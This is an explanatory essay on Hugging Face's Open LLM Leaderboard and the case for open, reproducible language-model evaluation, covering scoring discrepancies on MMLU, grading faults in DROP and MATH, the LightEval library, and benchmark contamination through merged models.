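# Thomas Wolf, the Open LLM Leaderboard and the case for open, reproducible evaluation

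## What the leaderboard was and what Wolf argued

Thomas Wolf is the chief science officer of Hugging Face, which runs a public website where people share AI models, datasets and software. He founded the company in 2016 with Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond, and he created its Transformers and Datasets code libraries. Since 2022 he has helped make the case for testing language models with open code.

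Hugging Face put that case into practice with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that it ran from 2023 to March 2025. The leaderboard ranked models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely cited benchmark of general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right option is "via protein transporters called GLUT4". The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness ("the Harness"), an evaluation library from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, to put questions to the models and mark their answers.

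A score can be good in three separate ways. It is reproducible if someone else can obtain it again with the published code, settings and model. It is comparable with other models' scores if the same procedure produced them all. It is valid if it reflects the ability that people take it to measure. A score can easily have one of these properties without the others. If two laboratories publish all their code but word their prompts differently, their scores are reproducible but not comparable. Giving a thousand models the same multiple-choice test under identical conditions doesn't show which of them writes good poetry, an example that Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, gave in a mid-2024 interview for Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*.

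### From failed reproductions to a public ranking

The leaderboard began when a Hugging Face team working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, tried to reproduce published results to compare with its own. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which Hugging Face published in June 2024, describes this as "a nearly impossible task" because papers and marketing releases gave scores without code to reproduce them. The team therefore ran the reference models itself in one setup, with the same questions in the same order. Fourrier says that Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall read the main papers of the time and chose the tests that appeared in all of them.

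At first the team evaluated a handful of models by hand. The ranking became popular with outside users, and after about six weeks Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib took it over and had to turn a research project into a working service. Fourrier told Latent Space that Wolf sent it to them once he saw that they were interested in evaluation. They were already building their own library, which became LightEval; the package listing for *lighteval 0.13.0* (2025) gives Habib, Fourrier and Wolf as its authors. Wolf also joined Tunstall, Habib and Fourrier in choosing the tests for the leaderboard's second version. On this account, he was more a sponsor and adviser of the leaderboard than its builder.

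The hosts of Latent Space date the leaderboard's launch to summer 2023. It launched no later than June, since Hugging Face had published a long post about a dispute over the rankings by June 23, the date on the company's profile page for Julien Launay.

A user who had trained an existing model a little further and wanted to know how good it was could upload its weights, the numbers that training produces, to Hugging Face's website and submit it for evaluation. Submissions joined a queue, which was first come, first served in the first version. From June 2024 logged-in users could vote for the models they most wanted to see evaluated, and the maintainers gave priority to a hand-picked list. Evaluations ran on the company's research cluster at the lowest priority, so any other experiment could displace them when the cluster was full, and sometimes the queue stopped moving. Hugging Face could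 afford to offer the service for free because the machines would otherwise have sat idle. In mid-2024 Fourrier estimated that evaluating a model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours and one with 70 billion about 20. The hardware rents for roughly $100 an hour, so those evaluations would cost about $200 and $2,000 at list prices.

The job ran a fixed version of the Harness, with the same parameters and hardware for every model. The results went into a public dataset, and the leaderboard page used those scores to rank the model by its average. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project in its early days, stressed in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* (2023) that the underlying evaluation data was public too, and that users searched it for suspicious results. Users could also repeat the run. In *Locally reproducible Leaderboard (v2) scores*, the user ekurtic asked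 whether Hugging Face would release the full pipeline, and a maintainer replied that it was already open source and pointed to the instructions.

By June 2024 the site had drawn more than 2 million visitors in ten months. The first version had ranked about 7,400 models, and outside users had submitted most of them. The final count of models is over 11,000, according to the evaluation team's page, Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. Fourrier said startups sometimes wrote to thank the team because a high rank had brought them a funding round.

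The leaderboard was for open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It left out closed models such as GPT-4, which their owners offer only through a paid interface. Two technical problems made closed models hard to include. First, the Harness marked multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, and Hugging Face noted in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (June 2023) that commercial interfaces do not always expose those probabilities. Second, the owner of a closed model can change it at any time, unlike weights that have already been downloaded, so the same test may later give a different score and outsiders cannot rerun it on the earlier model. Excluding closed models meant that the leaderboard lacked the strongest competitors. Wolf conceded in the slides for a 2024 lecture, *A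 little guide to building Large Language Models in 2024*, that proprietary models are typically closer to the frontier of performance.

### The argument for open evaluation

Reduced to its steps, the case for this kind of testing runs as follows.

1. A score depends on the testing procedure as well as on the model.
2. Developers have reasons to choose settings that flatter their own models.
3. Outsiders can check a score only if they have the code, the prompts, the model's outputs and its weights.
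4. So people who want to compare models should test them all with shared, open code.

The steps come from several sources, and Wolf is a named author of only some of them. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (2022), an early statement by von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, lists Wolf among its 19 authors. It criticizes results that nobody could reproduce, metrics that were poorly documented and not collected in one place, and a narrow focus on accuracy. It cites Edward Raff's 2019 study of 255 machine-learning papers, in which he could replicate only 63% of the reported results. In its own sample from EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, papers used more datasets and metrics over two decades, but fewer reported tests of statistical significance.

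Their remedy was a free service that ran any compatible model on the Hugging Face site through the same versioned code and stored its predictions publicly. A model's owner could decline to display a result, but other people could still see it. The later leaderboard shared much of this design, but it ranked models on a plain average of test scores. The researchers had wanted evaluation to cover efficiency, bias and robustness as well as accuracy, and their library could compute confidence intervals.

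The best-supported step in the argument is that the procedure affects the score, and Wolf has made this point in his own words. The 2022 paper had already described machine-learning systems as very sensitive to "small (and often undocumented) choices". In the recorded version of *A little guide to building Large Language Models in 2024*, Wolf said that models of one or two billion parameters do better when the library compares the likelihood of each full answer, adjusted for length, while well-trained models of 30 billion or more do better when they have to pick a letter. A tester who uses one method for both sizes will therefore favour one of them. In its June 2023 post, Hugging Face drew the same lesson from a dispute over MMLU scores. Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* credits that post to the company's founders, including Wolf, while Launay's profile lists it among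 Launay's articles, so it is probably safest to treat it as a joint text.

The claim about developers' motives comes from the Hugging Face team, which wrote in June 2024 that most of the published scores it had tried to reproduce relied on prompts or settings chosen "to give the best chances to the models". Lambert had made a similar charge against the makers of closed models the year before. Neither Lambert nor the team measured how common the practice was. Von Werra and colleagues, including Wolf, also called many self-reported comparisons unreliable, but they blamed missing statistical tests rather than self-interest, so their paper does not commit Wolf to the claim about motives. The argument does not depend on that claim, since two honest laboratories with different settings will still publish scores that nobody can compare. Self-interest is a further reason for someone other than the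 developer to run the test, but outside testing does not remove it, because a startup that can raise money on its rank still has a strong incentive to look for ways to improve that rank.

One of Wolf's lecture slides compares open and closed models, and its transparency entry for closed models reads "No ability to audit or understand performance". To check a score, a second tester needs the code and prompts to know what to repeat, and the weights to have a fixed model to repeat it on. Stored outputs let people who cannot spend $2,000 on a rerun read the model's answers and see how the library marked them.

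Strictly speaking, though, this inference is too strong. An outside tester can send questions to a closed model through its interface and mark the answers without access to weights or probabilities. If the tester treats several models the same way, their scores are comparable. But the tester can't promise that anyone will get the same scores next year. Lasting reproducibility therefore requires access to the weights, though some useful checking is possible without it.

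Hugging Face stated the conclusion most plainly in its June 2023 post, which called open, standardised and reproducible benchmarks "invaluable to the community" and said that comparison across papers would be impossible without them. The steps of the argument support this, since shared code makes scores comparable, and open code (with open weights) makes them reproducible. But no step concerns validity, which critics questioned early. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis said the leaderboard was tricking open-source developers into building models that were "useless for real usage", because its tests had little to do with what people want from a language model. Lambert, who admitted to some bias as a contributor, granted that the charge had "pieces of truth". He replied that companies know the scores are imperfect and can test candidates themselves, and that the ranking helps them find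 models they would never have heard of. This seems right as a defence of using the leaderboard to find models, but it doesn't settle how much the scores measure.

### Hugging Face's own interest

Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, sells hosting and support for open models, so it gains when more people use them. *It's getting harder to tell which company is winning the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Wolf told a London conference in May 2025 that the company's "business model is really aligned with open source" and that it wanted as many people as possible to share models. Such a company has a reason to serve open-source developers well, and also a reason to make their models look good. Wolf promoted the results too. According to Analytics India Magazine, he "made a lot of noise" when Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, reached the top of the table, a position that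 the MMLU dispute soon put in doubt.

Fourrier answered the worry by saying that the leaderboard had no commercial side. Nobody paid for an evaluation, and the company was spending money on "a gift to the community". That is a fair answer to any suspicion that developers bought their ranks, but it is weaker evidence that Hugging Face had nothing to gain, since a free ranking can still bring people to the site and to the models on it.

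The published code and outputs address a good part of the objection. If the staff had doctored a score, anyone with the hardware could have rerun the model and found the discrepancy, and people without the hardware could have inspected the outputs. But these checks would not reveal bias in what the staff decided before any code ran, such as which tests to use, how to word the prompts and which models to move up the queue, because results from a slanted choice of tests would still be reproducible. The leaderboard did not include closed models, so Hugging Face could hardly have used it to tilt a comparison between open and closed ones. Any bias was more likely to favor some open models over others, or to come from the attention that the ranking drew to open models as a group.

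Ownership became a more pressing question in September 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and said Nvidia could help improve model evaluation, among other things. Huang also described Nvidia as the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models there. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal was still pending in early December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target for completing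 it. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed before the deal, but if the sale goes through, any new ranking that Hugging Face runs will have to rank its owner's models alongside everyone else's.

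## Why the same test gave different scores

In June 2023 Falcon-40B, the open model whose first place Wolf had publicised, ranked above Meta's larger LLaMA-65B on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users found this odd because LLaMA-65B's score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, was nearly 15 points below the figure in Meta's paper. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and another researcher, Yao Fu, ran his own MMLU test, in which LLaMA scored higher than Falcon.

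The complaint reached the leaderboard's maintainers in a discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. One user blamed an outdated version of the Harness, which had a fault in how it split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The fault seemed to affect only LLaMA models, which would gain about five points on average from an update. Another user cited Fu's results, about 63 for LLaMA-65B and 49 for Falcon-40B. A maintainer replied that Fu's code also departed from the original test, because it had the models write out their answers.

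### Three ways to mark one answer

To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU. The first came from the team at the University of California, Berkeley, that created the benchmark, and Meta had adapted it for the LLaMA paper. The second was part of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an evaluation library from Stanford University. The third was the January 2023 version of the Harness, which had produced the leaderboard's first scores.

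All three implementations showed the model five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differed slightly. For instance, the Harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" above the options. Their scoring methods differed much more. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and each implementation used those probabilities differently.

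- The original code looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer.
- HELM lets the model produce its most probable next token and gives a point only if that token is the right letter.
- The Harness worked out the probability of each whole answer, letter and text together, and took the highest.

The glucose question from the previous section shows how these can disagree. The right option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option B is "only in the presence of insulin". Suppose a model's most probable next token, at 0.30, is "The", the start of a full sentence. The table shows the other probabilities, all invented.

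| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text, given the letter | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The original code marks the model right, because A is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong, because the model would have written "The". The Harness also marks it wrong, because the full text of answer B is the most probable.

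The Harness's method penalizes long answers because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below 1. Testers can correct for this by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by the number of tokens in the answer. The logarithms for A and B are −2.30 and −2.12. If A has 10 tokens and B has 7, the results are −0.23 and −0.30, so A wins and the model is now marked correct, although its knowledge of muscle cells is the same in all four cases.

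Hugging Face's results for four of the eight models show the effect over the whole test, in per cent:

| Model | HELM | Harness (January 2023) | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and by 7.8 under the original code, but loses to it by 3.9 under the Harness. The smaller LLaMA-30B also ranks above Falcon-40B under the first two and below it under the Harness. Adding a constant wouldn't convert one kind of score into another, because GPT-NeoX-20B's score rises under the Harness, from near the 25% expected from guessing to 33%, while the other models' scores fall. The three implementations differ in both prompt and marking, so these figures don't show how much of the difference in scores comes from each.

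Hugging Face kept using the Harness without naming a best method. It had considered choosing the method with the highest average score, which would have been the original code, but worried that limiting a model to the four answer letters helps weak models too much. While Hugging Face was writing its post, volunteers led by the user ollmer changed the Harness's MMLU code to match the original. Hugging Face then spent weeks rerunning every model with the new version. In July, a user complained in *Where did all of the Llama-1-65b fine tunings go???* that models built on LLaMA-65B had disappeared from the table just as Meta released Llama 2.

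Wolf contributed to the post, for which Hugging Face consulted both sides, including Julien Launay of the Falcon team and three members of the LLaMA team. LLaMA-65B scored higher than Falcon on MMLU after the correction, so Hugging Face published evidence against a result that Wolf himself had promoted.

### Naming the version

Anyone with the right code can reproduce both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, 48.8 and 63.6. Hugging Face ended its post with the commit hashes of the implementations, which identify the exact versions of the code, so that other people could check the scores.

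In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), EleutherAI developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues compare a benchmark to a game of telephone, in which each new group recodes the test and loses some details. Averaging MMLU over its questions instead of its 57 subjects also changes the result by several points. Biderman and colleagues report that users have come to treat a Harness task's name and the library version as a standard way to describe a test.

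Biderman and colleagues also ran several models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two common styles. In the cloze style, the prompt gives the question without the options, and the code compares how probable each answer is as a continuation. In the letter style, familiar from MMLU, the prompt includes the options and the model picks a letter. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% in the cloze style to 81.3% in the letter style, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Biderman and colleagues believe that Mistral and Meta used the letter style for their published ARC scores without documenting it, which confused people who tried to reproduce the scores.

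The choice of style can also mislead researchers. On the easier half of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze style and 26.5% with letters, which is close to guessing. EleutherAI had trained the model on its own dataset. Biderman and colleagues write that if letters had been the standard at the time, they could easily have concluded that the dataset was garbage.

Incompatible scores continued to appear after the 2023 fix. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* noted that model developers were still publishing MMLU results from non-standard prompts, and gave a Google post about Gemini as an example. Stanford responded by testing models itself with one simple prompt and publishing every prompt and prediction.

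### Reproducible scores that were wrong

Using the same version of the code makes a score repeatable, but that code may still mark right answers as wrong, which happened twice on the leaderboard.

In autumn 2023 Hugging Face added DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) to the leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and counts, sorts or calculates to find the answer. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other tests. In a thread on the update, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), the user binhtang described a question on which Mistral 7B gave the right answer, 10, but kept writing, so the code marked the whole text.

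Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traced the low scores to two faults. The scoring code converted numbers to a standard form, so that 10 became 10.0, but this failed when a line break followed the number, so a correct answer of "10" got no match. The code also ended each answer at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 down to 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. Many better models finished an answer, began a new line and invented another passage, following the pattern of the solved examples. They continued until they reached a full stop, and the extra words lowered their scores.

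Fixing DROP properly would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples. The full update had already taken eight years of computing time on graphics processors, much of it for DROP, so Hugging Face removed the benchmark. It had also found that the Harness followed DROP's official code very strictly. The scores therefore matched the published procedure and could have been reproduced by anyone, but they were a poor measure of reading or arithmetic.

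Hugging Face presented the episode as a success for open development. Outside users and a partner team, Zeno, did find the faults within weeks of DROP joining the leaderboard, by reading stored outputs. But the official code had been public for years, and although that allowed people to find the error, they only looked once a popular ranking produced scores that made no sense.

The second case took longer to fix. The leaderboard's 2024 overhaul had added MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult school and university problems. That July, the user invalid-access (2024) pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong model, had scored only 2.72. Another user, SandInTheDunes, passed on a report in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that the code had rejected correct answers from a leading Chinese model. A maintainer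 replied that such models did not follow the format of the examples.

The leaderboard's grading code for mathematics expected every solution to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct". A model that put its result in a box, as mathematicians often do, got no credit. The score therefore depended partly on formatting, although people who look up a mathematics score generally want to know how well a model does mathematics. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) also explains that the code could not read many intervals and matrices, and did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

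On February 14, 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had rescored all 3,751 models submitted to the second version of the leaderboard, using a new answer checker called Math-Verify. On average, models were credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled, and DeepSeek's almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in boxes. The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but some others rose by 200 places or more.

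The swap took three lines of code, but it came nearly seven months after the July complaint. In that time, anyone using the table to choose a model for mathematics had good reason to pass over some of the best ones. The comparison was unfair even though the same rule applied to every model, because the rule penalised a style of writing that some model families used far more than others.

### The order of the answers

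Even when the marking works as intended, a multiple-choice score depends on details unrelated to knowledge. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, used the Harness to test 11 models on altered versions of MMLU. When they shuffled the answer options in three subjects, five of the 11 models changed rank, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. Some of that movement may be due to chance, because three subjects make a small test.

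Their evidence from the full benchmark is stronger. Llama2-7B scored 41.8% with the options in their usual order, 66.4% when the right answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. The model was evidently strongly biased toward A. Across all the alterations, which included new symbols for the options and different scoring methods, the largest shift in ranking was eight places. Small changes to the wording of the instructions barely affected the ranking.

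Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found that reordering the answers could cause even frontier models to make mistakes, though it affected smaller models more. For Grok 4, reordering changed the results more than rerunning the test in the same order did. Higher accuracy does not guarantee stability. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that a two-stage prompt made GPT's MMLU answers less dependent on order without significantly changing its accuracy.

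The scoring method may matter more than answer order. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 3,679 questions in 26 different setups, each of which a reasonable tester might choose. On average, models got 60% of the questions right in all six answer orders, but only 31% right under both scoring methods, reading a written answer and comparing probabilities. Depending on the setup, gemma4-31b, the top model in the main setup, scored from 31% to 89%, and Mixtral-8x7B went from eleventh place to first, with a lead of three questions.

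The setups disagree about the winner even without the two that compare probabilities, a method some may consider unsuitable for chat models. Parupudi accepts that readers may want to drop those two. Of the other 24, Gemma4-31b won 16 and qwen3-14b won eight. With otherwise matching prompts, labelling the options with digits instead of letters changed the winner in every answer order. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the code could not read, so part of the spread may come from marking faults like those in the mathematics test. A leaderboard that uses a single setup does not show this variation, but its ranking still depends on the setup chosen.

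### LightEval: a second library

Hugging Face's *LightEval* (2024) describes how the company built its own evaluation library. Its researchers were training models with their own software and needed to test them during training. They started with the Harness and added more logging, support for models spread over many processors and their own experimental tests, until they had changed so much that they had a separate library. They released it on February 8, 2024, and warned users not to expect complete stability. The recommended citation lists Wolf, Habib, Fourrier, Hynek Kydlíček and Lewis Tunstall as authors.

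In the 2024 version, a LightEval task consists of a short function and one line in a table. The function turns each item of a dataset into a prompt, a list of possible answers and the position of the right one. The table line records which dataset and examples to use, how long an answer may be, which characters end it and which metric scores it, the choices that caused the trouble described above. The library applies a metric, or scoring rule, either to each answer or to the whole set at once. Even "exact match" has several versions. One accepts only identical text, another ignores spaces at the ends, and a third also ignores articles and capital letters. The library can save the result for every question, and this kind of record exposed the DROP faults.

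LightEval is still in use. Hugging Face's *Lighteval* documentation lists thousands of ready-made tasks and about ten ways to run a model, of which it recommends Inspect AI, an outside evaluation framework. Version 0.13.0 came out in November 2025, according to piwheels' *lighteval* release history. The Harness is also active, and EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.11* (2026) documents a February 2026 release.

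Hugging Face had complained about incompatible implementations, and LightEval added another. The leaderboard kept using the Harness, so LightEval did not split the public ranking. But LightEval included a ready-made list of the leaderboard's tests, and users who ran them would get scores with the same labels from different code. LightEval's designers somewhat reduced the risk of confusing these scores by tagging each task with its origin, such as "original" or "helm", so that users can run different implementations of a benchmark side by side.

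In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of library matters. They ran two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using LightEval and another library, Evalchemy, and keeping everything else the same. One model scored 26.6% with both. The other scored 22.2% with LightEval and 17.7% with Evalchemy, a gap of between one and two problems. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the libraries, because scores on this test varied by at least five points from one random seed to the next. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to eight points.

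Hochlehnert and colleagues then used LightEval to retest recent reasoning models under one procedure, with ten runs each on the smallest tests. Most of the small models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning on top of a DeepSeek model showed no significant improvement. This was a good use of a shared library, but using the same library did not lead two groups to the same conclusion. The developers of OpenRS, one of those model families, had also used LightEval and had reported large gains.

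A second library helps when researchers use it to test many models under one procedure and publish the version and settings, but copying its scores into a table next to scores from the Harness does harm. Reporting the library's name and version is also not enough, because LightEval can run a model through many different programs. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) warns that such programs differ in how they format prompts, split text and choose tokens, any of which may change a score.

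Another approach lets people keep their own libraries and standardises the records. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for results, down to the individual question. Its developers reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with Stanford's official ones. They could not compare the scores on one benchmark because the same published recipe had selected different questions. On others, they found empty or cut-off answers and random variation, but they could not always tell what had caused a difference when the records lacked details of how the model had been run.

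## Contamination and the competition for rank

Shared code and full records let other people repeat a score, but the repeated score may still be too high. One cause is contamination, where the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, Fourrier compared this to memorising the answers to one maths test. A pupil who does that will pass the same test every time but may fail a different one.

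A selection effect can also make a score too high, even when nobody has trained the model on the test questions. Someone who tests many variants of a model and publishes the highest-scoring one is choosing partly for ability and partly for luck.

When many similar models are tested, the top score is likely to be inflated by chance. The size of this effect is easy to estimate for GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems that was one of the leaderboard's six tests from late 2023. Suppose a model can solve 70% of all problems of this kind. The standard error of its score on 1,319 of them is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,319), or about 1.3 percentage points. If 1,000 equally good variants were tested and their errors were independent, the best score would on average be about 3.2 standard errors too high, or about 4 points. The model with that score would still solve only about 70% of new problems.

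Variants of the same parent tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.75 halves the expected gain, to about 2 points. Averaging six tests reduces the effect of luck further. But even a point or two can move a model up many places when hundreds of similar models have nearly the same score.

### Merged models

Merging made both problems common. Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by interpolating between them, with no further training. Free software made this quick, and the leaderboard tested the results at no charge, so one person could make many variants and keep whichever scored best.

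Merging also passed contamination from model to model. The thread in which Fourrier made the comparison with a maths test began with a report that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained questions from TruthfulQA, a leaderboard test about common misconceptions. A reply listed ten models in the top 20 that seemed to derive from those datasets, though two turned out to come from a cleaned copy. A maintainer ran an unfinished detection tool on the suspected models and reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. The tool needed token probabilities that the leaderboard had not saved, so checking every model would have taken a lot of computing.

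One suspect model could affect many others through merging. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, by the user rishiraj, discussed Marcoroni-7B-v3, whose ancestry included a close relative of a flagged model. Nobody in the thread proved that Marcoroni was contaminated, but people had merged it into many other models before its developers deleted it. Maxime Labonne, whose merges and tutorials many users built on, was "embarrassed" to have accidentally spread contaminated models and wanted them all flagged, including Labonne's own. Labonne added that the merges still seemed to work better than the clean models, and other users agreed, at least for chat and fantasy games. A contaminated model may therefore be useful, but its benchmark score doesn't reliably show how useful.

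The leaderboard began to hide merged models by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 complained that the setting cast suspicion on models that had repeatedly ranked first. Fourrier replied that people were now merging merges of models that no longer existed, so nobody could say what data had gone into them. Fourrier added that after a few rounds of merging, a model's test results often failed to carry over to actual use.

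### How much the top scores were inflated

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) measured contamination without access to training data. Their method compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a similar reference test, using about 20 models from established developers to correct for differences in difficulty. In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference test. Other models at that level would get about 37% on the original benchmark, but this one gets 72%, so they estimate that its score is 35 points too high. They count any such excess as contamination, whether it comes from training on the questions or from picking the best of many variants.

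They tested the method on models they had deliberately contaminated. With newly written questions as the reference test, it caught 60 of 61. They then applied it to the three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard as of May 4, 2024. The table gives the range of estimated inflation across the three, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Compared with a different benchmark | Compared with new questions | Compared with rephrased questions |
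|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29 to 30 | 7.2 to 7.6 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 22 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −3.8 to −2.9 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage sensibly) | 12 to 13 | −3.3 to −3.2 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | not tested | 0.7 to 1.4 | −1.8 to −1.4 |

Only the figures above 7 are statistically significant. The largest come from comparisons with a different benchmark for the same task, which are the hardest to interpret. For GSM8K that benchmark was MathQA, a multiple-choice test on which the models had to answer at once, whereas GSM8K lets them work through a problem. The scores of small models trained to reason in steps therefore look inflated even if the models are uncontaminated, and Microsoft's Phi-2 showed a gap of 36 points. The 22-point gap on ARC is more telling, because the next largest significant gap of this kind on ARC was under 13 points.

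The excess of about 7 points on new GSM8K questions is the best evidence that the top scores were too high, because those questions were the same type as the originals. Luck would give the best of 1,000 independent variants only about 4 points. But the lower confidence bounds for the three models are around 3 points, so selection alone could still explain the result. Dekoninck and colleagues suspected selection among the leaderboard's thousands of models and noted that people often chose merge settings by benchmark score.

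The models did about as well on rephrased questions as on the originals, so they had probably not just memorised the wording. But this does not rule out contamination, because models that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on rephrased questions passed the same check. A variant chosen because it happened to solve these particular problems would pass too, since it could usually still solve them when reworded.

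### Whether contamination changed the order

Contamination can inflate scores without changing ranks, because all the scores may rise together if every developer's training data contains the same leaked questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this with the question-by-question results that Dekoninck and colleagues had released. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of the same four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation between the rankings on original and newly written questions was 0.972.

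To check that their method could detect a distorted ranking, they added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K list. One fell 17 places when paraphrases replaced the original questions, and another fell 10. A control model that had seen only the legitimate training questions rose two places. But a model trained on paraphrased test questions rose three places, so the paraphrase check did not detect it. A comparison with new questions did expose that kind of training.

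Xiao and Cheng counted each of the 47 public models separately on each benchmark, for a total of 188 cases. They found only three in which both kinds of reference questions indicated an unusual advantage. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with an excess of 16 points over paraphrases. Dekoninck and colleagues had estimated only 2.8 points for the same model and comparison, and their result was not significant, so estimates for single models seem to depend heavily on the method.

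This reassuring result probably doesn't extend to the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The 47 models came from established developers such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba's Qwen team, while the leaderboard was full of community variants. The established models also differed widely in size and ability, so a few points of inflation will rarely change their order, but could decide the order among hundreds of merges of one parent model. The three top-ranked models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested showed no significant drop on paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng's main comparison would probably have missed their inflation.

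The two studies are therefore compatible. Contamination may have mattered little when choosing between Llama and Qwen but a great deal when choosing between the leading 7B merges. This is an inference, because Xiao and Cheng did not rank the community variants.

### Public questions and hidden questions

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that had called the leaderboard's models useless in practice, complained in 2023 that people were training on TruthfulQA answers and then announcing a win. It said Hugging Face should take the leaderboard down or adopt much better tests. Lambert defended the leaderboard in Interconnects, replying that outside users did most of its moderation and employees double-checked their reports. Some users plotted the spread of MMLU scores at each model size to find outliers. Lambert advised readers to compare the ranking with Chatbot Arena, which relies on human votes.

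Lambert was right that outsiders would do much of the checking. In one thread, MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* reported that every 7B model above a certain score appeared to be contaminated, and traced several of them to a model called Turdus. A maintainer flagged them all. But the evidence came largely from developers who had admitted the contamination or listed what their models were built from, and a less honest developer would have been harder to catch. The system was also slow. Another user in the thread had reported Turdus two days earlier and could post only once a day because the account was new.

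The maintainers took several other steps. They hid flagged models by default, required every submission to have a description page and a licence, and asked developers to label merges. They refused to automate flagging because, as they told CoreyMorris, in *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, people could use it against a competitor's model. Labels depended on the honesty of submitters, and fblgit, in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, was still finding unlabelled merges in the second version. Work on contamination itself stopped for a time while the small team prepared LightEval for release, according to a maintainer's reply to TNTOutburst, in *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*

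None of these measures resolved the underlying dilemma that the openness that makes a score reproducible also makes it easier to inflate. Because the leaderboard's questions were public, users could read the models' answers and discover that the code was marking some of them wrongly, but anyone could also train on those questions. The code was public too, so a developer could test hundreds of variants privately and submit only the best.

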